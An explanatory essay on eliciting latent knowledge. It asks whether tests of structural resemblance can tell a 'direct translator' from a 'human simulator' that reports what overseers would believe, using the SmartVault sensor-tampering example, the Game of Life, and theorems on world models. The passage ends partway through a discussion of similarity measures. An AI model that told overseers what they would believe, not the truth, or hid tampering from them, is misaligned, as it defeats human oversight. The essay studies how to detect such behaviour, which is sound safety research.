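# Does a human simulator's model of human beliefs also mirror the world?

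## What are a direct translator and a human simulator, and why test them by structure?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things the people asking cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem and describes two ways a trained system might come to answer questions. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe on seeing the same evidence, and reports that. The two give the same answers as long as the person would be right.

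One proposal for telling them apart is to check whether the internal states behind a system's answer are organised the same way as the part of the world the answer concerns. But a person's beliefs about the world also share much of the world's organisation.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators too intricate for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The central part of this AI is the *predictor*, a trained model that takes recent camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and produces a video of what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The AI searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate as good, such as a video in which the robber is stopped and the diamond is on its pedestal.

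Some sequences lead to that video without protecting the diamond. Someone may have swapped the diamond for a convincing fake or put a screen in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond *because* someone is going to tamper with the camera, the computation behind the forecast must include information about the tampering. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

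A reporter learns from examples with trustworthy answers, which people can't supply for plans they don't understand. The simplest scheme therefore trains it only on cases people can follow. A weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and human judges label each case with confidence. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly.

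### Two ways to answer

Christiano and colleagues make precise what the reporter might learn from this by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Each variable has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the variables that point to it. A very small net for the vault could have three variables: whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether there is a fake picture in front of the camera, and what the video shows. Arrows run from the diamond and the fake picture to the video.

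Inference in such a net means fixing the observed variables and computing probabilities for the rest. Following the arrows forward is easy, but working back from an observation to its causes can be very hard in a large net, because it means weighing all the explanations that could have produced the observation. In the small net, suppose a guard initially thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is there and an independent 1 per cent chance that a fake picture is in place. Suppose also that the video shows a diamond whenever either is in place. The chance of seeing a diamond is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.01), or 0.901. After seeing one, the guard should believe there is a 0.9 / 0.901 chance, about 99.9 per cent, that the real diamond is there.

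The predictor's net may be much larger than the guard's and include variables that the guard's net lacks. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits some fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory, under conditions that look innocuous to a person. From the action sequence, the predictor infers that the memory will fail and the diamond will leave the building. Both the predictor and the guard predict that the video will show a diamond, but the guard infers that the diamond is still in the building.

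Real neural networks are surely messier than a Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues grant. They use the Bayes net as a test case because a training method that is supposed to work for any predictor has to work for one that uses a Bayes net.

The direct translator starts from the predictor's conclusions. For each variable in the human's net, there should be some function that computes its value from the predictor's variables. The human might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to the value that covers its location. It then answers questions using the relevant human variables. In the transistor case, it answers that the diamond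 is gone.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot precisely specify which functions are the right ones, or even show that such functions must exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both make good predictions because both correspond to reality. On this view, direct translation combines the two correspondences, mapping the predictor's variables to the world and then the world to the human's variables. The idea of a direct translator therefore already relies on a likeness to the world, before anyone proposes to test for it.

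The human simulator takes from the predictor only what the human would see: the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the predicted remainder of the video. It enters these into the human's net, runs inference as the human would, and reads off the answer. With the guard's numbers, it reports that the diamond is almost certainly safe. The predictor's conclusion about the transistors can affect this answer only through the predicted video, which doesn't reveal it.

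### Why training does not choose between them

Training adjusts the reporter to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Every label in the SmartVault's training set is a correct human judgement. The direct translator gives the true answer and the human simulator gives the human's answer, so on these cases their answers match and their losses are identical. If the human judges sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. Without such mistakes, the two reporters give different answers only after training, when a stronger AI finds plans that leave a human confident but wrong.

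Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that an engineer supplies. Even if every label is right, the model can fit the training data perfectly either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch. More generally, the paper considers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. It proves that a training strategy may then produce a simulator of the evaluator if it doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a learnable pattern, then every agent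 that performs optimally in training is a simulator of the evaluator.

The theorem about the faultless evaluator establishes that a risk exists but doesn't quantify it. Christiano and colleagues likewise say only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, would find. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and humans share one set of variables, which sets aside *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the variables the predictor uses and those the human uses. The ambiguity would therefore remain even if translation were trivial.

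These results cover only strategies that judge an agent by its behaviour, so they don't rule out a strategy that examines how the reporter arrives at its answers. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement that followed the 2021 report, said that better data would probably not be enough and that a solution would probably need a term in the loss that depends on the model's structure. Christiano and colleagues had already tried several penalties of that kind, such as penalties on complexity and computation time, and had found a case where each one fails, but none of these penalties tests for structural resemblance.

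### What it is to share a structure

A metro map shows which stations connect and leaves out nearly everything else. In *Isomorphism*, Chimes invents a network of five stations to show when two such maps match. On the English map, a line joins Marybone to each of the other four stations (Trafalgal, Oxbridge, Eastweston and Charlesburrough), and another joins Eastweston to Charlesburrough. On a Spanish map, a line joins Huesto to each of the other stations, and another joins Esteoeste to Carbon.

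Someone who reads no Spanish can still match the stations on the two maps by their connections. Huesto must be Marybone, since no other station has four connections. Esteoeste and Carbon must be Eastweston and Charlesburrough, in either order, which leaves Patata and Puente de Buey for Trafalgal and Oxbridge, also in either order. Two stations then connect on one map exactly when their partners connect on the other. Pairing Eastweston with Patata and Charlesburrough with Carbon would break this, because Eastweston connects to Charlesburrough but no line runs from Patata to Carbon. Of the 120 ways to pair the five stations, four preserve all the connections, and the connections alone can't show which of those four is correct.

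A *structure-preserving map* matches the parts of one system to the parts of another so that when parts of the first are related, their partners in the second are related in the corresponding way. In symbols, a map f from system A to system B preserves a relation R on A if, whenever R(a, a′) holds, S(f(a), f(a′)) also holds, where S is the corresponding relation on B.

The condition requires only that every connection on the Spanish map also hold on the English one. If the line between Esteoeste and Carbon is erased, the Spanish map omits a connection, but all its remaining connections still hold on the English map. The maps no longer have an exact two-way match, which mathematicians call an isomorphism. Useful models need to be able to leave things out. As Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) point out in *Structural representations*, good maps are simplified and selective. *Structural resemblance*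 is the degree to which a structure-preserving map exists between a set of internal states and some target.

The parts need not be marks on paper. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, gives the case of the brain's primary visual cortex, where neurons that lie near one another stand for neighbouring areas of the visual field. Nor do the relations have to be spatial. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe how a probabilistic model can resemble the world in its causes and probabilities, with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If pressing the lever brings food, then the lever variable in the rat's model should influence the food variable in a corresponding way. The probability that the model gives to a certain sight, given a lever, should follow how levers actually look to the rat, and its prior probability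 for levers should follow how often the rat meets one. A Bayes net has just these ingredients, so it can share structure with a vault much as a metro map shares structure with a railway. (Some philosophers go further and ground what a state represents in such resemblance.)

### The proposed test

To test a reporter, we first find the internal states that its answer depends on. We then check whether a structure-preserving map leads from those states to the relevant part of the world, so that the state for the diamond is related to the states for the robber and the camera in the same way that the diamond is related to the robber and the camera. A direct report should pass because it depends on the predictor's model of the vault. We might expect a report of someone's opinion to fail, since an opinion about the diamond changes with the picture, regardless of what happens to the diamond.

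Christiano and colleagues come close to this idea when they discuss interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. A search for a neuron that tracks whether the diamond is there might instead find one that tracks whether a human *thinks* it is there. They suggest that this neuron's relations to other neurons might rule it out, but only for the easy case, where a single neuron answers the question. They warn that when a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter can in effect make up the structure that its examiners are looking for.

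The test involves the *world*, with its vault, diamond and robber, and three models. The *predictor's model* is the predictor's model of that world. The *human model* is the model of the world that exists in the observer. The *nested human model* is the copy or approximation of the human model that a human simulator has to contain to work out what the observer would believe. ARC supposes that the predictor's net and the human's net both reflect the same underlying reality.

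The difficulty starts with that supposition, because the nested human model is a model of a model of the world. To simulate the guard, a reporter needs states that stand for the guard's variables for the diamond, the fake picture and the video, with dependences similar to those in the guard's net. The guard's net has those dependences because what a camera shows in a real vault does depend on diamonds and screens, so a copy of the net also mirrors the vault's structure. The states behind a human simulator's answer may therefore pass the test even though the probability they give for the diamond being there, 99.9 per cent, is badly wrong.

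## Why would a model of human beliefs share the world's structure?

The case for expecting a human simulator to pass the test comes down to four lines.

1. People succeed in the world because their model of it preserves some of its relations.
2. An accurate nested model preserves the relations of the human model.
3. One structure-preserving map followed by another is itself a structure-preserving map.
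4. So the nested model preserves some of the world's relations.

Line 3 is elementary mathematics. Whether the rest holds depends on what we mean by "some", "because" and "accurate", and on whether a reporter needs a nested model to answer as a person would.

### Joining two maps

Let h map each part of the world to the matching part of the human model, and let k map each part of the human model to the matching part of the nested model. Suppose R is a relation in the world, such as a screen changing what a camera shows, and S and T are the corresponding relations in the human model and the nested model. If both maps preserve the relation, R(w, w′) implies S(h(w), h(w′)), which implies T(k(h(w)), k(h(w′))). So the combined map k∘h preserves R, even if nobody ever compared the nested model with a vault.

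The nested model inherits a relation from the world only if the human model preserves that relation and the nested model copies it faithfully. If the human model preserves 90 of 100 relations in the world, and the nested model faithfully copies the human version of 90, at least 80 survive both steps, because at most 20 are lost. If each figure is 50, none may survive, because the nested model might copy only what the person has got wrong. So partial accuracy in both models isn't enough, and the nested model has to be accurate about the part of the human model that is right about the world.

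### A glider in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which we can check the maps cell by cell. The whole world in this example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor reasons about individual cells, while people see only the total number of live cells in areas of the grid and think in terms of a short list of objects, such as the glider, a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally.

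Coordinates give the column, counted from the left, and then the row, counted from the top. A glider's location is the top-left corner of the three-by-three square around it. A glider at (4, 10) at step 30 can have live cells at (5, 10), (6, 11), (4, 12), (5, 12) and (6, 12). At step 31 the live cells are (4, 11), (6, 11), (5, 12), (6, 12) and (5, 13), which is a different shape. At step 34 they are (6, 11), (7, 12), (5, 13), (6, 13) and (7, 13). These are the original five cells, each moved one column right and one row down, so the glider is now at (5, 11).

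A person can work out where the glider will be without computing each cell, using the rule that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A glider at (4, 10) will be at (5, 11) four steps later.

We can picture this as a square with the arrangement of cells at step 30 in the top-left corner and the arrangement at step 34 in the top-right. Below them are "glider at (4, 10)" and "glider at (5, 11)". The top edge applies the cell rules four times, and the bottom edge applies the human rule once. Both sides run downwards and apply h, which replaces a pattern of cells with its name and location. The square *commutes*, meaning that going across and then down gives the same result as going down and then across. If F is four steps of the cell rules, G is the human rule, and w is the arrangement at step 30, then h(F(w)) = G(h(w)). Here h preserves the relation "turns into, four steps later".

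A human simulator adds a second square underneath, with its own internal states for the two glider locations and its own rule G′ for getting from one to the other. If the lower square also commutes, then k(h(F(w))) = k(G(h(w))) = G′(k(h(w))), so the simulator's states track the cells. Christiano and colleagues' simulator runs the human inference procedure itself, so the lower square commutes exactly. In this example, the procedure discards every history of objects that doesn't fit the cell counts.

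The human model leaves out a lot, including the shapes the glider passes through between steps 30 and 34. It sorts confusing regions into two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable". An active region turns stable on 10 per cent of steps and emits a glider on 2 per cent. The cell rules are deterministic, so these percentages stand in for detail that people can't see, and the square commutes only on average for active regions.

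Sometimes the human model is wrong. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up that ARC's report replaced, describes people who have no concept of a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. They mistake it for "soup", their word for an active region, and think there is almost no chance that it will emit a billion gliders. The write-up also describes hypothetical soup that regulates its own cell count so that it looks like still life.

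The self-regulating soup is the more worrying case because the square still commutes even though the region is never still. People label the region "still life", their rule predicts that still life stays as it is, and their next count leads them to the same label, as predicted. A mismatch appears only if the hidden activity disturbs something people can see, such as a passing glider.

Commuting is therefore a weak condition when we can choose the labels. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, an essay on when a simplified model is a good one, points out that an empty model predicts perfectly everything it tracks, because it tracks nothing. It also considers a natural requirement for a reporter, that going from the world to the predictor's model and then translating should give the same result as going straight from the world to the human model. The human simulator is the translation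 that satisfies this requirement.

### When the maps are only approximate

Real models rarely match the world exactly. The essay on commutative diagrams leaves "approximately" to intuition, but we can make it precise by measuring the distance between states of a model. If the two routes round the upper square end at most a distance a apart, the two routes round the lower square end at most b apart, and k multiplies distances by at most L, then the two routes round the whole figure end at most La + b apart. The term La bounds the person's error after k, which may magnify it, and b bounds the error the simulator adds.

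For example, suppose a person's rule misplaces a glider by up to 0.1 cells per move, the simulator misplaces the person's estimate by up to 0.05 cells, and k doesn't stretch distances. After one move, the simulator is off by at most 0.15 cells. It may be off by less, since the two errors can cancel.

Errors also build up over many moves, because each move starts from the result of the previous one. If the nested rule leaves existing errors the same size, the limit on the error grows steadily, reaching 15 cells after 100 moves. If the rule magnifies existing errors by a factor of c at each move, the limit after n moves is 0.15 × (cⁿ − 1)/(c − 1). With c = 1.1 and n = 100, that is more than 20,000 cells. A nested model can therefore share the world's structure closely from one moment to the next and still be almost useless for predicting where things will be much later.

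### Does success require a model?

The argument also works only if people's success depends on a model that preserves the world's relations. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove something close to this. They use "regulator" to mean anything that acts to control outcomes. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where the system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and the goal is to hit the bird. They call regulation successful when the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, is as low as possible.

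They prove that the simplest regulator to achieve this makes one fixed response to each state of the system. Suppose a regulator's responses to some state sometimes led to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator can't have been optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one and drop the rest. That leaves a function from states to responses, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They conclude that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

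This isn't enough, because a function from states to responses need not preserve any relation among the states. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) notes that a regulator which merely repeats the system's state back would count as a model of it. A regulator that responds the same way to every state can count as a model too. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so it never has to infer the state. The theorem measures success by how little outcomes vary, so a hunter who misses every time would count as successful. Conant and Ashby allow that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism that the theorem's definitions are loose and that its proof doesn't clearly establish its main claim.

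Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a repaired version. Whenever a system keeps things within some target range, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as inputs arrive. But the theorem covers even a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the observer has to interpret it as having one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial, and stress that the interpretation depends partly on the observer.

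Two more recent theorems come much closer to supporting the claim about people. Both measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and that an optimal agent must have learned an exact one.

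In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. They recover these probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 35 per cent of the time. For each k, we ask the agent to bet on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times in 20 pulls, and then to pull the lever. An agent that chooses optimally will bet on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7. We can infer from this switch that the probability is roughly 7 in 20, even if the agent has no explicit record of that number.

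For an agent that can handle goals with up to n successive parts, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075. Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

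Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, these results concern relations between states. They still leave gaps that matter for a guard watching a vault, including how well an agent must model rare events. If P is 0.01 in the formula above, the error can be almost 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore know nothing about an unusual transition, such as someone tampering with a camera.

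Another gap appears when the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that even an optimal agent then need not know the underlying world. For example, a guard whose only job is to keep a picture of a diamond on the screen could do it perfectly without knowing anything about the diamond. Cifuentes does extend the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world, but the extension works because the goals still refer to the world's true states. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that do well on average, and concludes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between two states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

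Richens and colleagues show that competence at goals determines how one moment leads to the next, but generally not which of two simultaneous variables influences the other, so it doesn't settle every arrow in a Bayes net either. An agent does have to learn the direction of influence if it copes with enough changes to its environment, of the kind Richens and Everitt study.

People don't fit the assumptions of these theorems exactly, but they do carry out long plans in many different situations. It is therefore reasonable to expect their models to preserve the world's relations for common events that their goals depend on. This doesn't establish that people succeed because their models preserve those relations. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in an agent's choices, but they note that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan.

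They also consider an agent that performs well by the standard of its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure recovers the agent's model. If we applied it to a person who planned consistently on false beliefs, it would recover those beliefs.

### Does simulating a person require a copy of their model?

A simulator may not need the SmartVault guard's model to predict the guard's answers. With the three-variable net, the guard's answer to whether the diamond is there depends only on whether the video shows one. The answer is 99.9 per cent if it does and zero if it doesn't. A reporter could store those two answers in a two-row table and match the guard every time. The table would have no state for the fake picture and nothing corresponding to the arrow from the fake picture to the video.

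If "human simulator" means anything that gives the answers a person would give, then a human simulator does not necessarily share the world's structure. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a human simulator as a reporter that runs inference in the human's Bayes net.

Lookup tables quickly become impractical, since a full table for a single question needs more than a billion rows with just 30 yes-or-no observations. But a network could still rely on shallow rules, such as answering "yes" whenever the picture looks normal. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent whose goals all concern the very next step need not have learned the environment's transition probabilities. They do this by constructing an agent that is optimal whatever those probabilities are. A reporter that answers one question at a time differs somewhat from such an agent, but it also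 has no long plan that would force it to learn how events follow one another.

Variety in what the guard hears could force the model towards a real copy. Suppose the guard hears that thefts have become common and now starts from a 50 per cent chance that the diamond is there. After seeing a diamond on the screen, the guard is 0.5/0.505, or about 99 per cent, sure that it is there. If the guard then hears that 20 per cent of cameras have a fake picture in front of them, that falls to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. The table needs new rows for every such change, while the three-variable net keeps the same arrows and needs only new starting probabilities.

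We can extend Richens and Everitt's theorem to this case by treating the guard's reasoning as the process that generates the data. A reporter that kept matching the guard's answers under enough changes of this kind would then have to learn an approximate causal model of that reasoning. So we have reason to expect nested models in capable reporters trained on many situations, though this doesn't prove that any particular reporter has one. We need experiments to find out whether real networks build such models.

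Even a perfect copy is limited to what the person models. The guard has no variable for the transistor fault that corrupts the camera's memory, so a faithful copy has none either. The copy also reproduces any dependence that the guard wrongly believes in. This limit can move, because ARC defines the human's net to include whatever people have come to understand with the help of AI assistants, within a fixed computing budget. As that help improves, the human model preserves more of the world's relations, and so does an accurate copy of it. Better-informed overseers would therefore make a simulator's internal states more like a direct translator's, but would also leave fewer questions on which the two disagree.

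### Beliefs about states are not copies of the states

So far we have compared two models' variables and rules. A working reporter may contain something different, because a person who can't see the diamond assigns probabilities to the different places it might be.

Suppose a machine keeps a diamond in one of three boxes, A, B or C. Every minute, a lamp lights over a box chosen at random. The machine then either puts the diamond in that box or leaves it where it is, with equal probability. A guard knows these rules and can see the lamps but not the diamond. Each time a lamp lights, the guard should halve the probability of each box, then add one half to the box under the lamp. If the guard starts out sure that the diamond is in A, a lamp over B changes the probabilities to 50 per cent A and 50 per cent B. If a lamp over C comes next, they become 25 per cent A, 25 per cent B and 50 per cent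 C.

We can draw each of the guard's beliefs as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each box. Every lamp moves the point halfway towards one of the corners. After ten lamps, the point could be in any of 59,049 places. With more lamps, the possible points trace out a fractal called the Sierpiński triangle, which has triangular holes at every scale, even though the machine has only three states.

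The pattern depends on what the guard can see as well as on the machine. If the boxes were transparent, the guard's belief would always be at one of the three corners. If the guard could see neither the diamond nor the lamps, the belief would move steadily towards the centre, where each box has a one-in-three chance. The machine is the same in all three cases. Its rules do affect the beliefs (the point moves halfway because the machine moves the diamond half the time), but the arrangement of the beliefs is not a copy of the arrangement of the boxes.

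An agent's memory tends to hold beliefs. In the recent theorems on world models, the agent knows which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops that assumption and points out that what the agent knows about the world must then be implicit in its memory. Wentworth considers an agent that receives information in stages and stores as little as it can while still making optimal decisions. It might later face any of a wide range of decisions, varied enough that any two different beliefs call for different actions in at least one of them. Wentworth shows that the contents of its memory then match, one for one, the probabilities it should give to the possible states, rather than the states themselves.

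A predictor that sees only part of the world is in the same position as the guard, so its states needn't copy the world either. A direct translator and a human simulator may both fail if we test a reporter by looking for the layout of the boxes, but both may pass if we look for the rules by which things change.

### Training on cases where people are right

The simplest training scheme uses only cases that people can follow. In the Game of Life, it would include gliders crossing empty space and leave out soup that looks like still life.

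A person might preserve half of the world's relations, and a simulator half of the person's, with no relation surviving both. Training on correct answers makes this less likely, because it rewards the simulator for reproducing human conclusions that are true, and true conclusions come mostly from cases where the human model has the relevant relations right. The simulator's model of human beliefs is therefore more likely to share the world's structure.

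The same selection also hides the differences between the human model and the world, because the training cases include only situations where both lead to the same answer. If we compared a simulator's internal states with the world on those cases, the resemblance score could be very high. To find where its states differ from the world, we would need cases like the corrupted camera memory, where the guard is confident and wrong, and some other way of knowing what had happened to the diamond.

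## Can a resemblance score separate the two, or only rank them?

Because the predictor's model is more complete than a person's, we might expect a structural resemblance score to rank the direct translator above the human simulator. We might also hope to find a cut-off between their scores. An example from Christiano and colleagues is small enough to check this by hand.

### Strange correlations

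A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Over a certain range of action sequences, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber. It also has a 1 per cent chance of tampering with its own sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 per cent of the time.

Some of the action sequences have a feature, X, that looks harmless. For example, the vault might keep accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and gives tampering a 49 per cent chance when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, so still gives tampering a 1 per cent chance. Both put the chance of a successful defence at 1 per cent.

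The direct translator reports the predictor's figures of 49 per cent for tampering and 1 per cent for a safe diamond. The example treats the two events as independent, so the chance of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5 per cent.

The human simulator starts with what a person would conclude from the video. In the human net, the chance that the diamond looks safe is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond therefore assigns a probability of 0.01/0.0199, about 50 per cent, to tampering and the same to a real defence. They assign a probability of 0.0001/0.0199, about 0.5 per cent, that both happened. If the diamond doesn't look safe, the person concludes that neither happened.

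The simulator takes the video from the predictor. When X is present, the predictor assigns a probability of 1 − (0.51 × 0.99), or about 50 per cent, to the diamond looking safe. The simulator's probabilities are therefore about half the person's when averaged over the videos the predictor expects.

| When X is present | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
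| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent as the simulator's chance of both events. Their footnote on the 25 per cent figure multiplies the person's probability, given a safe-looking diamond, by the predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe. The same rule gives 0.5% × 50%, or 0.25 per cent, for both events, so they seem to have left out the multiplication by 50 per cent. This doesn't affect their point, because the chance of both would be about 6 per cent if the simulator treated the events as independent. Either figure therefore shows a strong negative correlation, and they design a consistency penalty around it.

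The owner of the vault cares most about the videos in which the diamond looks safe. On those videos, the simulator gives about a 50 per cent chance that the diamond is actually safe. The predictor's figures imply a chance of 0.01/0.495, or about 2 per cent.

### Counting shared arrows

Christiano and colleagues don't score these nets for resemblance, so the scoring here is our own extension of their example. The predictor's net has three arrows, which run from X to tampering, from tampering to how the diamond looks, and from the diamond's real safety to how it looks. Suppose these are also the true dependences in the world. The human net lacks only the arrow from X to tampering. A score that counts shared arrows gives the predictor's net 100 per cent and the human simulator's copy of the human net 67 per cent.

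We can now add 997 arrows that both nets get right, about doors, lights, guards and so on, none of which touches the variables in the example. The simulator's net then shares 999 of 1,000 arrows and scores 99.9 per cent, but it still gives tampering a 25 per cent chance instead of 49. By adding more such arrows, we can bring the score as close to 100 per cent as we like without improving the answer.

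Even a full resemblance score wouldn't guarantee a good answer. Suppose the person suspects that X matters a little and raises the chance of tampering from 1 to 2 per cent. This adds the missing arrow, so all the arrows match, but the simulator gives tampering a 33 per cent chance and a safe diamond 17 per cent.

Researchers who try to learn causal graphs from data have a similar problem when they grade their results. They commonly use the structural Hamming distance, which counts the arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to correct a graph. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) points out that this measure can favour an empty graph when the true graph has few arrows. If the true graph has five arrows, an empty graph has five errors, while a graph with all five arrows and six extra ones has six. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016)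 notes that such penalties also treat all arrows as equally important.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, show that a single wrong arrow can cause several wrong predictions or none. They take a true graph with five variables and make two copies, one with an extra arrow and one with a reversed arrow. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of variables, they check whether each copy correctly predicts how setting the first variable affects the second. The copy with the extra arrow gets all 20 right, while the copy with the reversed arrow gets eight wrong. They propose the number of wrong predictions as a better distance.

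This distance also misses some differences. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) prove in *Adjustment Identification Distance* that for distances of this type, a graph with every possible arrow is at distance zero from a graph with none. For our four variables, Peters and Bühlmann's distance counts one error in 12 predictions. The error arises because the human net has no arrow from X to tampering, so someone who used it with real data would take the correlation between them as a sign that tampering causes the memory access. The distance doesn't detect the person's actual mistake, which is to give tampering a 1 per cent chance when X is present, because it takes its probabilities from true data and checks only whether the graph picks out suitable variables to adjust for.

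### Same model, different evidence

Two people can also have identical models and disagree because they know different things. Christiano and colleagues imagine one person operating the SmartVault while another watches, and assume both use the same Bayes net. The camera might have a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes there was no tampering.

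Such disagreements can be large. In the earlier three-variable net, the guard who sees a diamond on the screen is 99.9 per cent sure that it is there. A colleague who put a fake picture in front of the camera learns nothing from the video and stays at the initial 90 per cent. A thief who set up the picture and then took the diamond puts the probability at zero. All three have the same variables, arrows and conditional probabilities, so any score that compares only the structure of their models rates them equally.

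We could instead compare the models' current states by checking whether the state for the diamond changes when the diamond moves. This helps only if the test includes situations that look the same to the observer but actually differ, and we know what really happened in each. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such a pair. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond, but a human simulator gives the same answers in both.

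### A direct translator with almost no structure

So far the translator has scored at least as high as the simulator, but this order can reverse. Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for a single question. A direct translator then has to represent only a few human concepts, while a human simulator still needs the person's whole model to answer well.

If the only question is whether there was tampering, the translator could be a function from the predictor's states to a single variable. With only one variable, the translator has no arrows between variables. It therefore shares none of the three arrows in the small example and none of the 1,000 in the large one, while the simulator shares two and 999. The simulator scores far higher, even though its answer is wrong and the translator's is right.

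The scores depend on which states we include in the comparison. If we include only the reporter's own states, the simulator scores higher. We could add the predictor's states, since the translator's answer also depends on them, and this would restore the translator's full score. But the simulator would get a full score too, because its answer depends on the predicted video, which the predictor works out from those same states. Leaving out any states that affect the answer only through the predicted video would rank the translator higher, but then we would be separating the two reporters by checking what their answers depend on, before comparing any structures.

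### How researchers score networks

Trained networks don't come with labelled variables and arrows, so most measures compare how two systems respond to the same inputs. In the proposed test, one system would be a description of what is really happening in each situation.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems using the same N inputs. For each system, it computes how similar the internal states are for every pair of inputs, which gives a list of N(N − 1)/2 numbers. A second function then compares the two lists (*ReSi*, 2024, a benchmark for such measures). The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that this avoids matching the two systems' states directly. If the second function is a correlation, RSA returns 1 when the similarities in one system rise and fall exactly in step with those in the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

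*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares tables of similarities between inputs, after subtracting each neuron's average activity. In the linear version, X and Y contain the two systems' activities, with one row for each input, and the score is

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The score multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the overall size of each table, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

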